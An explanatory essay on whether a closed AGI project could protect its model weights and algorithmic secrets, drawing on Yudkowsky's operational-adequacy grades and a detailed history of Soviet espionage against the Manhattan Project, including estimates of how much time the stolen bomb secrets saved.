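# Could a closed AGI project keep its secrets? The record from the Manhattan Project to AI trade-secret theft

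## What would it mean for an AGI project to keep its work secret?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and an AGI project is an organisation trying to build it. Definitions vary in detail. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI edited by Ajeya Cotra, quotes that definition to dispute the commentator Dean Ball's claim that a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, already met it. Secrecy matters whether or not AGI has been achieved, because the companies closest to it already hold things that rivals and foreign governments would like to have.

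Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* lists model weights and algorithmic secrets as the key assets that AI laboratories must protect. Model weights are the very large set of numbers that make up a trained AI system, and a thief who copies them can run the system without training it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished ideas and methods that make AI training cheaper or better. These secrets are valuable even without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. On that trend, a rival who lacks the last year's ideas needs roughly three times the computing power for the same result.

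Weights and ideas need different kinds of protection. Weights are a digital file that a project can keep on a few well-guarded servers. Ideas sit in code, documents, chat logs and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some ideas are so short that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to pass them on. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their own task needs, so that fewer people could give away the whole. A project might secure its weights and still lose its ideas through an insider, someone with legitimate access who takes or passes on secrets. A thief who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

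Closure is a project's ability to keep its code, designs and key ideas within a trusted group instead of publishing or sharing them. Operational security, or opsec, covers the measures that stop outsiders and disloyal insiders from taking what the project has decided to keep. A project can have either without the other. For example, a company with good opsec may have guards on every door but still publish its best results, and a team that doesn't share its work may still leave its code on an unlocked laptop.

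### Yudkowsky's standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for both in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. He wrote the document in November 2017 as an informal reply to an AI researcher who wanted to know what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI staff tried several times to revise it but were never happy with the result, and in May 2022 they released the original almost unedited. Its examples are therefore old, though Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote under the post that in 2022 he still knew of no project close to adequate on every count.

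The six dimensions are trustworthy command, research closure, strong operational security (opsec), commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset", and enough resources to compete at the frontier. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. The researcher had asked Yudkowsky to describe minimal, adequate and good performance on each dimension. He did so, but said he tends to see only "adequate" and "not adequate". His grades for closure and opsec follow.

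| Grade | Closure | Opsec |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff know that some colleagues want to keep code, architecture and certain ideas from outsiders, and they tolerate it. Nobody has to publish an obviously powerful discovery. In practice somebody always objects that another group will publish much the same thing in six months, and holding back carries a moderate personal cost. | Random people cannot wander through the building. |
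| Improving | Some of the staff understand why certain code, designs and lessons must not reach the wider machine-learning community. They form a closed silo inside the project, with the leadership's approval. Colleagues accept caution about publishing and do not read it as vanity or as a way out of writing papers. | "Your little brother cannot steal the IP." The project encrypts its material, and members of the silo sign non-disclosure agreements. |
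| Adequate | Everyone on the project understands closure and agrees with it. Whenever some staff do not need a piece of information, the project confines it to those who do. | A major government cannot steal the work silently without a non-routine effort. All members go through screening like that for a government security clearance. The code runs in a server room with no connection to outside networks, with cleared guards inside, and not on Amazon's rented machines. |
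| Excellent | (Yudkowsky gives no such grade.) | Military-grade or national-security-grade protection. |

The closure column is mostly about attitudes, because locks do not help much when half the staff think the secrecy is silly. A project moves from "improving" to "adequate" when the whole organisation, rather than a tolerated minority, accepts the need for secrecy. The opsec column is more a list of concrete security requirements.

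Yudkowsky asks for this much secrecy because he expects that making an AGI safe will take longer than making it work. He foresees a period of at least a year in which the project has a system that it cannot yet use safely, but that someone else could make dangerous simply by removing the safeguards. On this view, a leak during that period is fatal because it puts the system in the hands of whoever is least willing to wait.

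The other numbers in the document follow from this one. Opsec has to protect both the code and any information that would let a rival recreate it within, say, a year. The project needs enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less careful competitors, and he wants two years for the grade "adequate". Lead time here means how long the front-runner has before a rival can do the same thing, and the project stays closed largely so that its own publications don't shorten that time.

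The argument depends on its premise about the gap. Someone who thinks that safety work will add only a few weeks, or that a stolen system would do little harm, has no reason under this argument to put guards in the server room. They may still want guards for commercial or military reasons, but those reasons would support a different and probably laxer standard.

Yudkowsky was also uneasy about his own top grade for opsec, because he found it hard to see how a project could seek military-grade security without doing harm. He thought that any organization able to deploy that sort of force would be unlikely to offer trustworthy command or a commitment to the common good, and that the attempt itself would push people towards a bad way of thinking about AI. On command, he thought it would be excellent if Iceland's government suddenly grasped the danger and gave a project sanctuary, but that trying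 to arrange anything of the kind would probably make matters worse. A project could therefore improve its opsec grade by giving up control of what it was guarding.

Readers of the post found gaps. Ofer noted that even with adequate closure and excellent opsec, researchers can resign and use everything they have learned to join or found a competitor. Raemon asked how anyone would teach or test the ability to keep a confidence, since neither section of the post explains it. lc answered that clearances mainly screen out likely spies and do little for discretion. He added that a project can test discretion directly by promising someone in one section a bonus for extracting restricted information from another, then checking whether anyone there reports the questions.

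### The objection from the Manhattan Project

People who doubt that an AGI project could keep its work secret usually cite the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Soviet agents infiltrated it even though it had the army's backing, a war to justify its rules and a main laboratory hidden in the desert at Los Alamos.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives two reasons for comparing an AGI project to the Manhattan Project. The early history of nuclear weapons resembles the situations that people foresee for advanced AI, and governments may increase the resemblance by deliberately copying the Manhattan Project. The bomb also provides something close to a natural experiment, since all five major powers in World War II tried to build one.

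In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Toby Ord estimates from the American and British record that even if an AI group matched the security of Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be just behind, leaving the group almost no lead to use for safety work. Design details escaped from top-secret committees in wartime, and they may well escape faster from a commercial firm in peacetime, whose staff can leave for a competitor. AI secrets are also more portable, since some can be passed on in a conversation.

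Together, these points make a serious case against relying on secrecy. The Manhattan Project, the best-guarded project of its age, could not meet the standard, and a modern company starts from a weaker position. On this argument, making secrecy a condition of safe AGI amounts to declaring safe AGI impossible, so it is better to choose plans that would still work after a leak. Some critics go further and favour distributed development, which means building advanced AI in several places, or in the open, instead of in one closed project.

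Ord draws a narrower conclusion. He argues against the plan of building powerful AI first and turning to safety at the last moment, and advises doing the safety research alongside. He also raises the best objection to his own estimate, which is that only the Soviet Union among the wartime powers spied so successfully, and it had unusual advantages, including years of investment in spy networks and a supply of recruits who believed in communism. He grants that this objection has some force, but guesses that spying will continue to work for those who choose to use it. He suggests that a belief in open technology could one day motivate leakers as communism once did.

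A weaker point in the argument is its range of two months to two years, which is too wide when the lead to be protected is about a year. A project whose ideas leak after two months loses nearly all of Yudkowsky's margin, while one whose ideas leak after two years keeps all of it. A rival also needs time to turn a leaked idea into a working system, so the real lead is the delay before the leak plus that time. Concluding that secrecy fails because spies got in ignores both delays.

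### Four questions inside one word

Part of the difficulty is that "secret" can mean different things. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a law-review article about governments, classifies secrets by their structure rather than their subject matter: how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Secrets range from deep, where outsiders have no idea that anyone is hiding anything, to shallow, where outsiders know that something is hidden but not what it says.

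Pozen's concern is democratic accountability, and theft calls for a slightly different list of questions: what the project is hiding, from whom, for how long, and whether the owner notices if somebody steals it. These four questions apply to Los Alamos, the later nuclear and defence leaks, the programmes that kept their secrets, and the AI companies. A programme can do well on one and badly on another.

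A project may try to hide its existence, its ideas, its designs or the finished product. Hiding its existence is the most ambitious aim and often the least necessary. Pozen, drawing on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, observes that people who know of a shallow secret can decide whether to look for it, while the targets of a deep secret cannot, because they don't know there is one. The work of every large AI company is a shallow secret in this sense, and foreign intelligence services know where to look. The work of the project Yudkowsky had in mind would be one too. Bensinger thought that project should announce itself loudly, so that good people would join it instead of starting competitors.

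The American bomb project tried to hide its existence, but its secrecy gave it away. Ord recounts that in 1940 Soviet scientists concluded the United States must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. He also singles out another kind of secret, the fact that a technology is possible at all. No security system can keep that secret after the technology's first public use. Governments hesitated to pay for a bomb that might take decades or never work, and the Soviet Union enlarged its programme in 1942 and again straight after Hiroshima had shown that a bomb could be built.

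The distinction between a design and a product is clearer for bombs than for AI. Someone who stole a bomb design still had to find uranium and build the factories. Someone who steals a model's weights already has the product, although they still need computers to run it.

A project can keep its work secret from some groups and not others. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress as well as from Germany. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* cites this to support its prediction that the leaders of an AGI project will conceal their progress from the public and from competitors, partly for fear that someone will shut them down. That kind of secrecy may succeed completely even if a foreign intelligence service reads everything. In Yudkowsky's two columns, closure keeps ideas from the general machine-learning community, and opsec guards against the likes of Russian intelligence.

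Who learns a piece of information can be almost a matter of luck. Ord writes that the Soviet physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his way to the Moscow laboratory and asked some local children for directions. One of them directed him over the fence to where "they're making the atomic bomb". Yet the countries with most to gain seem to have overlooked several discoveries that appeared in prominent journals and would have helped their programmes. One was the creation of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The Soviet Union found the neptunium article three years late, after its spies had drawn its attention to plutonium.

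Few secrets have to be kept forever. An AGI project would need to keep its secrets for as long as a copy would do damage, which on Yudkowsky's account means a year or somewhat more. The United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the atomic bomb, within a week of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned the report because he expected the scientists to scatter after the war and take their knowledge with them. He preferred to release a good deal at once and guard the rest strictly. But according to Ord, the first edition accidentally included a sentence on reactor poisoning, a technical problem that the censors had meant to leave out. They removed the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions sentence by sentence learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

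Secrecy also depends on whether the project would notice a theft. The "adequate" grade for opsec takes this into account, since the test is whether a major government could steal the work *silently* and by routine means. A theft that was noticed and took unusual effort would not by itself fail that test. A project that knows of a theft can tighten its controls, warn its government or change its schedule. Otherwise, it will go on planning around a lead that it no longer has.

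The historical evidence omits thefts that nobody discovered, so a programme with a clean record may merely have failed to catch anyone. Undetected leaks are probably a bigger problem for ideas than for model weights, because monitoring software may detect someone copying a very large file off a guarded server but not two researchers talking over dinner.

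## How did Soviet agents get inside the Manhattan Project?

At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos during the war, and others worked elsewhere in the Manhattan Project. The officials who wrote the project's internal history in 1944 wrongly believed that prompt action against each spying attempt they detected had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. This claim is on a page that the Department of Energy accidentally held back when it declassified the rest of the history, according to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014).

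### The security system

The project was hard to guard because it was so large. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and Ord estimates that around 500,000 worked on it at some point. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, from the common form. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, the other possible bomb material. Scientists at Los Alamos designed the bombs, university laboratories in Chicago and Berkeley did much of the research, and thousands of outside firms held contracts.

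General Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security", and the Army applied it to almost everything. The National Counterintelligence Center's official American history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, describes how this worked. Officials divided up plant blueprints so that no one person could learn much about the whole plant. They told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. Most workers did not know what their own plant produced. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product.

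Laboratories needed written agreements before they could exchange information. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, listed what Chicago and Los Alamos could share and named the people who could share it. They excluded information about weapons, production reactors and schedules. To discuss the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

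Security staff also read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for mentions of the project. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. The office advised the Army to let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news about the sites, because complete silence would have attracted more attention.

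The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), citing the official history, reports more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who should not have had it, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. For example, in 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons that mentioned the energy contained in uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided the pamphlet was harmless.

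Los Alamos was an exception to the rule of compartmentalisation, but it had plenty of other security. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a nine-and-a-half-foot fence around the technical area, with floodlights, alarms and military police, and a second fence around the town. From December 1943, censors read all personal mail. Until late 1944, residents could leave the area only in an emergency.

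Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion. Anyone who could work better with a document could see it, and the laboratory held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that people there talked too much about the project as a whole. The two men compromised by admitting scientific staff to the colloquium but not technicians. Groves still banned talk of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information.

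The scientists were often careless as well. Night patrols picked up about thirty documents a week that somebody had forgotten to lock away.

Many scientists thought that compartmentalisation was slowing the project down. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that without it the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month and said that the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". Groves believed that people worked better when they kept to their own jobs. Nobody can test Szilard's figure, but Oppenheimer, who had to get the bomb designed, considered the colloquia essential for solving hard problems, according to the Nuclear Museum's website.

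Because of the exception, a spy on the scientific staff could learn far more than a spy in the workshops, and Soviet intelligence had spies in both places.

### The spies and what they passed on

Moscow knew about the bomb before the Army took over the American programme. In September 1941, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report, which set out what British scientists had learned about making a bomb. Ord calculates that the Soviets had the summary at about the same time as American scientists learned of the British work, or slightly earlier. So Soviet intelligence officers knew from the beginning what kind of information they wanted.

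The Soviets' most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German theoretical physicist. He had been a Communist Party activist and took refuge in Britain after the Nazis came to power. When he began work on the British bomb project, he let a German communist leader know that he had information for Soviet intelligence. He later said he was in "continuous contact" with Soviet intelligence from then on (Walton, 2023, *How Oppenheimer's atomic bomb secrets were really stolen by Soviet Russia*).

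Fuchs came to the United States with a mission of British scientists. He first worked on the theory of the control system for the gaseous diffusion plant, one of the factories at Oak Ridge that separated uranium-235. As a member of the scientific staff at Los Alamos, he could attend meetings that cut across the laboratory's divisions. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), a study by a historian at the laboratory, concludes that Fuchs knew at least something about the work of every major part of Los Alamos. Hardly any other senior researcher understood both how to produce the fissile material and how to design the weapon.

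Fuchs passed on data about separating uranium and, by October 1945 according to Ord's chronology, very detailed information on the implosion bomb. In this design, conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a nuclear chain reaction. In his confession, Fuchs said that he had subordinated his conscience to the Party and divided his mind so that one part could be at ease with his colleagues while the other spied on them. He later accepted money, but told his courier that he had done so to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that Soviet officers used payments to bind their agents morally.

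Theodore Hall was nineteen and the youngest scientist at Los Alamos when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and volunteered to spy. He was a communist who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen. According to notes from the archives of the KGB, the Soviet civilian intelligence service (which had other names during the war), he argued that nobody could take the bomb away from other countries, so the Soviet Union ought to follow its progress to avoid being open to blackmail at a peace conference. In the 1990s he still defended his spying on balance-of-power grounds and suggested that an American monopoly might have led to atomic war.

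Hall gave the Soviets information on uranium separation and implosion. Because he and Fuchs did not know about each other, Soviet scientists could check one account against the other and be more confident that the FBI had not planted the material.

David Greenglass knew much less physics. He was an Army sergeant and machinist in the division that made the explosive parts of the implosion bomb, so he knew the shapes of the charges and how to cast them. His link to Soviet intelligence was his sister Ethel's husband, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group of Soviet agents. Greenglass supplied information on the charges and on the initiator, a small device that starts the chain reaction from the centre of the plutonium. He also handed over a sample of part of the triggering mechanism.

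*Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) first publicly identified the fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer. It draws on FBI files, including a few dozen pages scattered among tens of thousands. Seborer, an Army technician who had studied electrical engineering, moved from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos in December 1944. He worked in the group responsible for the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators simultaneously. His whole family had communist ties. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet purchasing agency in New York.

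Historians disagree about Seborer's importance because nobody knows what he handed over. Needleman claimed it was the "formula" for the bomb. But according to a 1947 KGB message, Moscow had hardly used the group to which Seborer almost certainly belonged. Klehr and Haynes suspect that the group had earlier worked for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The *New York Times* suggested in 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies, but Carr thinks this very unlikely. As a technician, Seborer had access only to what his job required, which meant the firing circuit, some measuring techniques and perhaps some knowledge of how to assemble the weapon.

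Carr's argument assumes that people followed the access rules. That is reasonable for documents in other divisions, but less so for those at the next desk, because the laboratory allowed safes to stay open while an authorised person was watching them. Even so, Fuchs, who was on the staff, could obtain far more than Greenglass or Seborer, who were not, which suggests that compartmentalisation limited the damage wherever the laboratory kept to it.

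George Koval's case shows that an agent in a narrow post could still be valuable. Koval, an American engineer and GRU agent, worked on initiators at a plant in Dayton, Ohio. After his death, the Russian defence ministry disclosed that Soviet engineers had prepared the initiator for their first bomb to his specifications. Compartmentalisation limited Koval to a small part of the bomb, but Moscow had other people reporting on the rest.

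Two more spies helped the Soviets learn about production. Alan Nunn May, a British scientist, provided a 162-microgram sample of uranium-235 and data on the Canadian reactor at Chalk River. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge.

The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project. Ord cites a postwar Soviet estimate of the same number, and adds that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, had about 3,000 pages for a single review in 1944. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees are known to have been spies.

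Money was rarely the main motive. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to "the good of the world" worked better, and some of the people they approached were disgusted to be offered even compensation for their time. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the United States was openly sending it vast amounts of goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. A scientist who would never have helped Germany could tell himself that he was giving an ally something it had been unfairly denied. The Soviets called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out through the same airfield as the official shipments.

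### Why counterintelligence failed

The project's security officers caught some Soviet sources. In February 1943, the FBI and the Army learned that communists at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. Officials dismissed the suspects and, when possible, drafted them into the Army to keep watch on them in harmless jobs. Another Berkeley scientist lost his post in 1944 after meeting Soviet consular officials. In April 1944, the FBI discovered that a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information from employees of the Chicago laboratory. One of the employees dismissed there, a reserve officer, had classified papers in his luggage when he reached his new posting in northern Canada.

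The government did not prosecute these people. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) discusses the Chicago chemist Clarence Hiskey and his contact, the Soviet GRU officer Arthur Adams. The Army, the FBI and the Justice Department feared that arrests would draw public attention to the bomb before it was ready. Adams escaped FBI surveillance in 1944 and left the country. Quietly dismissing a known source kept the project secret and ended that person's access, but the government lost a good chance to find out who else was involved.

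Groves also put hiding the project first. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, its wartime secrecy had three aims: to prevent spying by the Axis powers, to prevent spying by allies such as the Soviet Union, and to limit knowledge at home, by keeping the project's own scientists from seeing the whole and politicians and the public from learning that it existed. He thinks officials broadly achieved the first and third aims but failed to stop Soviet spying.

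The project's success in keeping secrets from the Axis is the least informative of these results, because the Axis seems never to have seriously tested its security. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that officials found no evidence of Axis espionage against the project during the war, and Ord thinks that German and Japanese spying achieved little in general.

Officials kept the project secret from most of Congress. Groves worried that Congress would cut off the money if it learned how much he was spending, or would put the project's leaders through hostile investigations afterwards. Early funds came from the general Army budget. By February 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next year, so the Secretary of War and two colleagues briefed three House leaders, who promised to get the money through without revealing its purpose. They briefed Senate leaders in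 June. In 1945 Congressman Albert Engel, who had heard rumours of waste, demanded to inspect the sites, and the War Department persuaded him not to object on the floor of the House. He and four other congressmen toured Oak Ridge that May.

This priority affected the security that Groves built. Compartmentalisation, press censorship and lectures about loose talk protect well against gossip, newspapers and curious politicians, but they do much less to stop a trusted physicist who wants to help another country. Groves told Congress after the war that his security organisation had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on rooting out disloyalty.

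Responsibility for catching spies was also divided. By agreement, the Army handled people who worked for the military or under its control, and the FBI handled much of the rest, so a Soviet agent who met a project scientist could concern both. Relations between the two were hostile, although the National Counterintelligence Center describes formal channels through which Army field teams could get FBI information. The division probably contributed to the failure but was not its only cause, since both had worked on the early Berkeley case and solved it.

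The project needed people it had reason to distrust. Many of the best physicists of the time sympathised with the Soviet Union or had friends who did. Groves weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute, and later wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

Oppenheimer was the clearest example of someone cleared despite security concerns because the project needed him. His wife and brother had been communists, and he had given money to party causes until 1942. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Pash recommended that the Army warn Oppenheimer about the Espionage Act and assign him bodyguards who would also keep watch on him. The following month, Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared regardless of what was in his file, because he was "absolutely essential to the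 project". Groves later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him.

Groves was right about Oppenheimer. Walton writes that Soviet archives now show beyond doubt that Oppenheimer was not an agent, and that Stalin's spy chiefs were frustrated that they had failed to recruit him. Fuchs, however, had passed British vetting. MI5, Britain's security service, knew that he opposed the Nazis but had no reliable evidence that he was a communist. The Americans accepted him as part of the British mission, and Groves later blamed the British for failing to detect him.

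A stricter rule against communist associations would therefore have excluded the director of Los Alamos but, given what MI5 knew, would still have let Fuchs in. It might have stopped Hall, who had been politically active at college, or Seborer, who came from a large communist family. Nobody can say how many loyal scientists it would also have excluded, or how much it would have delayed the bomb.

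Some of those scientists might also have worked for a rival. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven allegations of spying, and he later built missile systems for China.

### How the spies came to light

In 1946, May became the first major atomic spy to be publicly exposed. Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk, had defected in Canada the year before. Fuchs and Hall went undetected longer, until American codebreakers found references to them in Soviet cables.

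The codebreaking programme, later called Venona, ran from 1943 to 1980. The Army's codebreakers deciphered nearly 3,000 messages, according to the Nuclear Museum. Soviet officers used covernames for their agents, so reading a message did not immediately identify anyone. Investigators had to gather details of an agent's work and movements from the cables and look for a person who fitted them. British and American intelligence matched the covernames "Charles" and "Rest" to Fuchs this way in 1949.

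By then Fuchs was back in Britain, working at the atomic laboratory at Harwell. MI5 sent James Skardon to question him. Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 was certain he had spied, without saying how it knew, and repeatedly let him think he could keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs denied everything at first but confessed after several interviews. British authorities arrested him in February 1950. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he received a fourteen-year sentence.

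His confession led to others. According to the Nuclear Museum, Fuchs identified his American courier, the chemist Harry Gold, on 22 May 1950 from photographs brought by the FBI agent Robert Lamphere. Gold confessed and named Greenglass, whose arrest led to the Rosenbergs, his sister and her husband. Greenglass testified against them, and both were executed in the electric chair.

Venona had identified Hall too, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him, and the government had no other strong evidence. It could not use secret evidence in court, and it did not want Moscow to discover that American codebreakers were reading its messages. So it let him go, and he had a career as a biologist in Britain. The public learned about him in 1995, when the government released the decrypts. By then, according to Klehr and Haynes, former KGB officers had published memoirs about an atomic spy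 called "Perseus", with invented details that pointed away from Hall.

The cables that the codebreakers managed to read did not mention Seborer's group. After the war he took a job at a Navy sonar research laboratory. Security officers there questioned his communist connections more than once but found no sign that he had been a spy. In 1951, shortly after the Rosenbergs were sentenced to death, he left for Europe with his brother, his brother's wife and her mother. They eventually settled in Moscow.

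The FBI learned about Oscar Seborer by chance. In 1954 Needleman began asking Jack Childs, a senior American communist who was also an FBI informant, to help him get news of the Seborer family. The following year Needleman told Childs, with some irritation, that Oscar had been "in New Mexico" and refused to spell out what that meant. The FBI could not question many people about Seborer without making Needleman suspicious of Childs, who was becoming one of its best sources on Soviet ties with the American party. Agents used a worried letter from a relative as their excuse for a few interviews and kept the rest of what they knew secret. The public did not learn of the case for more than sixty years.

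Koval's part in the Soviet bomb became public only when President Putin made him a Hero of Russia, after his death in 2006. The American authorities had good reasons for silence in several of these cases, but a reader of the published record in 1990 would have known of only two of the four spies since identified at Los Alamos, so any count of atomic spies is a minimum.

### What the delay cost

The project kept the secrets it needed to keep from Germany and Japan for as long as it needed to. Soviet agents obtained ideas, designs and tiny samples, but not a finished bomb. The project was very bad at noticing theft. The National Counterintelligence Center dates the first knowledge of spying at Los Alamos to the late summer of 1945, after the war had ended, and finding Fuchs took four more years.

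Meanwhile, the project's leaders made important decisions without knowing what Moscow had learned. When the Smyth Report came out in August 1945, neither Groves nor the people who thought it revealed too much realised how many of the omitted details Soviet spies had already passed on. Fuchs kept his access to secret work in Britain. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the Los Alamos plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, about five months before Fuchs was arrested.

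## How much time did the stolen bomb secrets save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Nobody can know when it would have done so without spies, and historians' estimates of the time saved range from none to about three years. They disagree partly because the stolen papers covered both designing a bomb and making the material for it, and help with one did not always bring the bomb closer.

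### Gun and implosion

An atomic bomb needs a critical mass, which is enough fissile material, packed closely enough, to sustain a chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun-type design, in which an explosive charge fired one lump of uranium-235 down a tube into another. Only the two lumps together made a critical mass. The gun was fairly easy to design, but the uranium was very hard to make. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and Ord writes that the Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 per cent.

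Plutonium is easier to obtain. A reactor makes it from uranium-238, the common form, and chemists can separate it from the remaining uranium because it is a different element. But reactor plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, whose atoms split on their own and release neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, those neutrons would start the reaction before the two lumps had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. Implosion uses shaped charges as lenses to focus the blast inwards, which squeezes the plutonium fast enough to avoid this. Squeezing also reduces the amount of plutonium needed, because the critical mass falls with the square of the density, so a bomb that doubles the density needs only a quarter as much.

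Fuchs and Hall both told Moscow that a plutonium gun would not work. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) calls this the most valuable data the two men supplied. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian said the information was completely new to the Soviets, who had no plutonium of their own to measure.

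This is usually said to have mattered so much because the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore. Groves had secretly bought up nearly all the known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo (97 per cent of the supply, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*). In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where their own uranium would come from. The low-grade ore they could get was good enough for making plutonium, but separating uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive.

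Separating the uranium isotopes seems to have been a bigger obstacle to a uranium bomb than the quantity of ore. Ord estimates that each American uranium bomb needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, while the plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes to make several bombs. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and Holloway thinks that if they had produced it sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb. Implosion let the Soviet Union build a bomb before those plants were ready.

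### The estimates

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb, which means the intelligence saved roughly two or three years. He based this on the existing strength of Soviet physics. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, close to the figure in Britain's secret MAUD report of the same year. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish it. Khariton later became the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, and Holloway interviewed him and several of his colleagues.

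This is good evidence that the Soviets would eventually have built a bomb without the stolen secrets, but weaker evidence for when. Holloway seems to have estimated 1951 or 1952 by informed judgement, without working through a schedule of the tasks. He also wrote before Russia released most of its records, although he said in 2018 that the new material would not change the fundamental story.

American forecasts from the time give Holloway's date some support. A CIA history quotes an October 1946 intelligence estimate that the Soviets would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that it would take five years. According to Gordin, none of the forecasts he reviews explicitly allowed for espionage, so they are close to predictions for a Soviet Union without spies. But the forecasters also lacked much other information, including when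 the Soviet project had started. Gordin also found that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949, so the forecasts' agreement with Holloway is weak evidence.

Gordin himself doubts that the spies saved much time, if any. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), his history of the American atomic monopoly, he argues that the Soviets spent so long checking and adapting the stolen data that they may not have finished any sooner. He accepts that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty.

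His evidence is how the Soviet project handled the material. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the project for Stalin, suspected a trap. When the MAUD summary reached Moscow in 1941, nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Beria thought the information was too good to be true. Even after the war, according to Schweber and colleagues, the project set up parallel teams to confirm what the spies had reported, with German scientists at the core of the effort.

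Secrecy inside the project caused further duplication. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin said that only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read the spy data, and that they had to sign a promise not to spread it. Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell most of his colleagues that the data existed. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), reporting on Holloway's research, says that Kurchatov suggested promising lines of work in meetings and seminars and left the physicists to investigate them independently. Some of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for brilliant intuition.

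In a reply to a reader of *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) similarly says that the saving is hard to quantify because the Soviets redid all the work themselves. This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, but the secrets could still have saved time, because checking a design is normally much easier than inventing one. The benefit is clearest when the secret is a warning about a dead end. A team that learns a plutonium gun will fizzle can confirm it by measuring one property of the metal, and may avoid spending a year or more on the wrong weapon.

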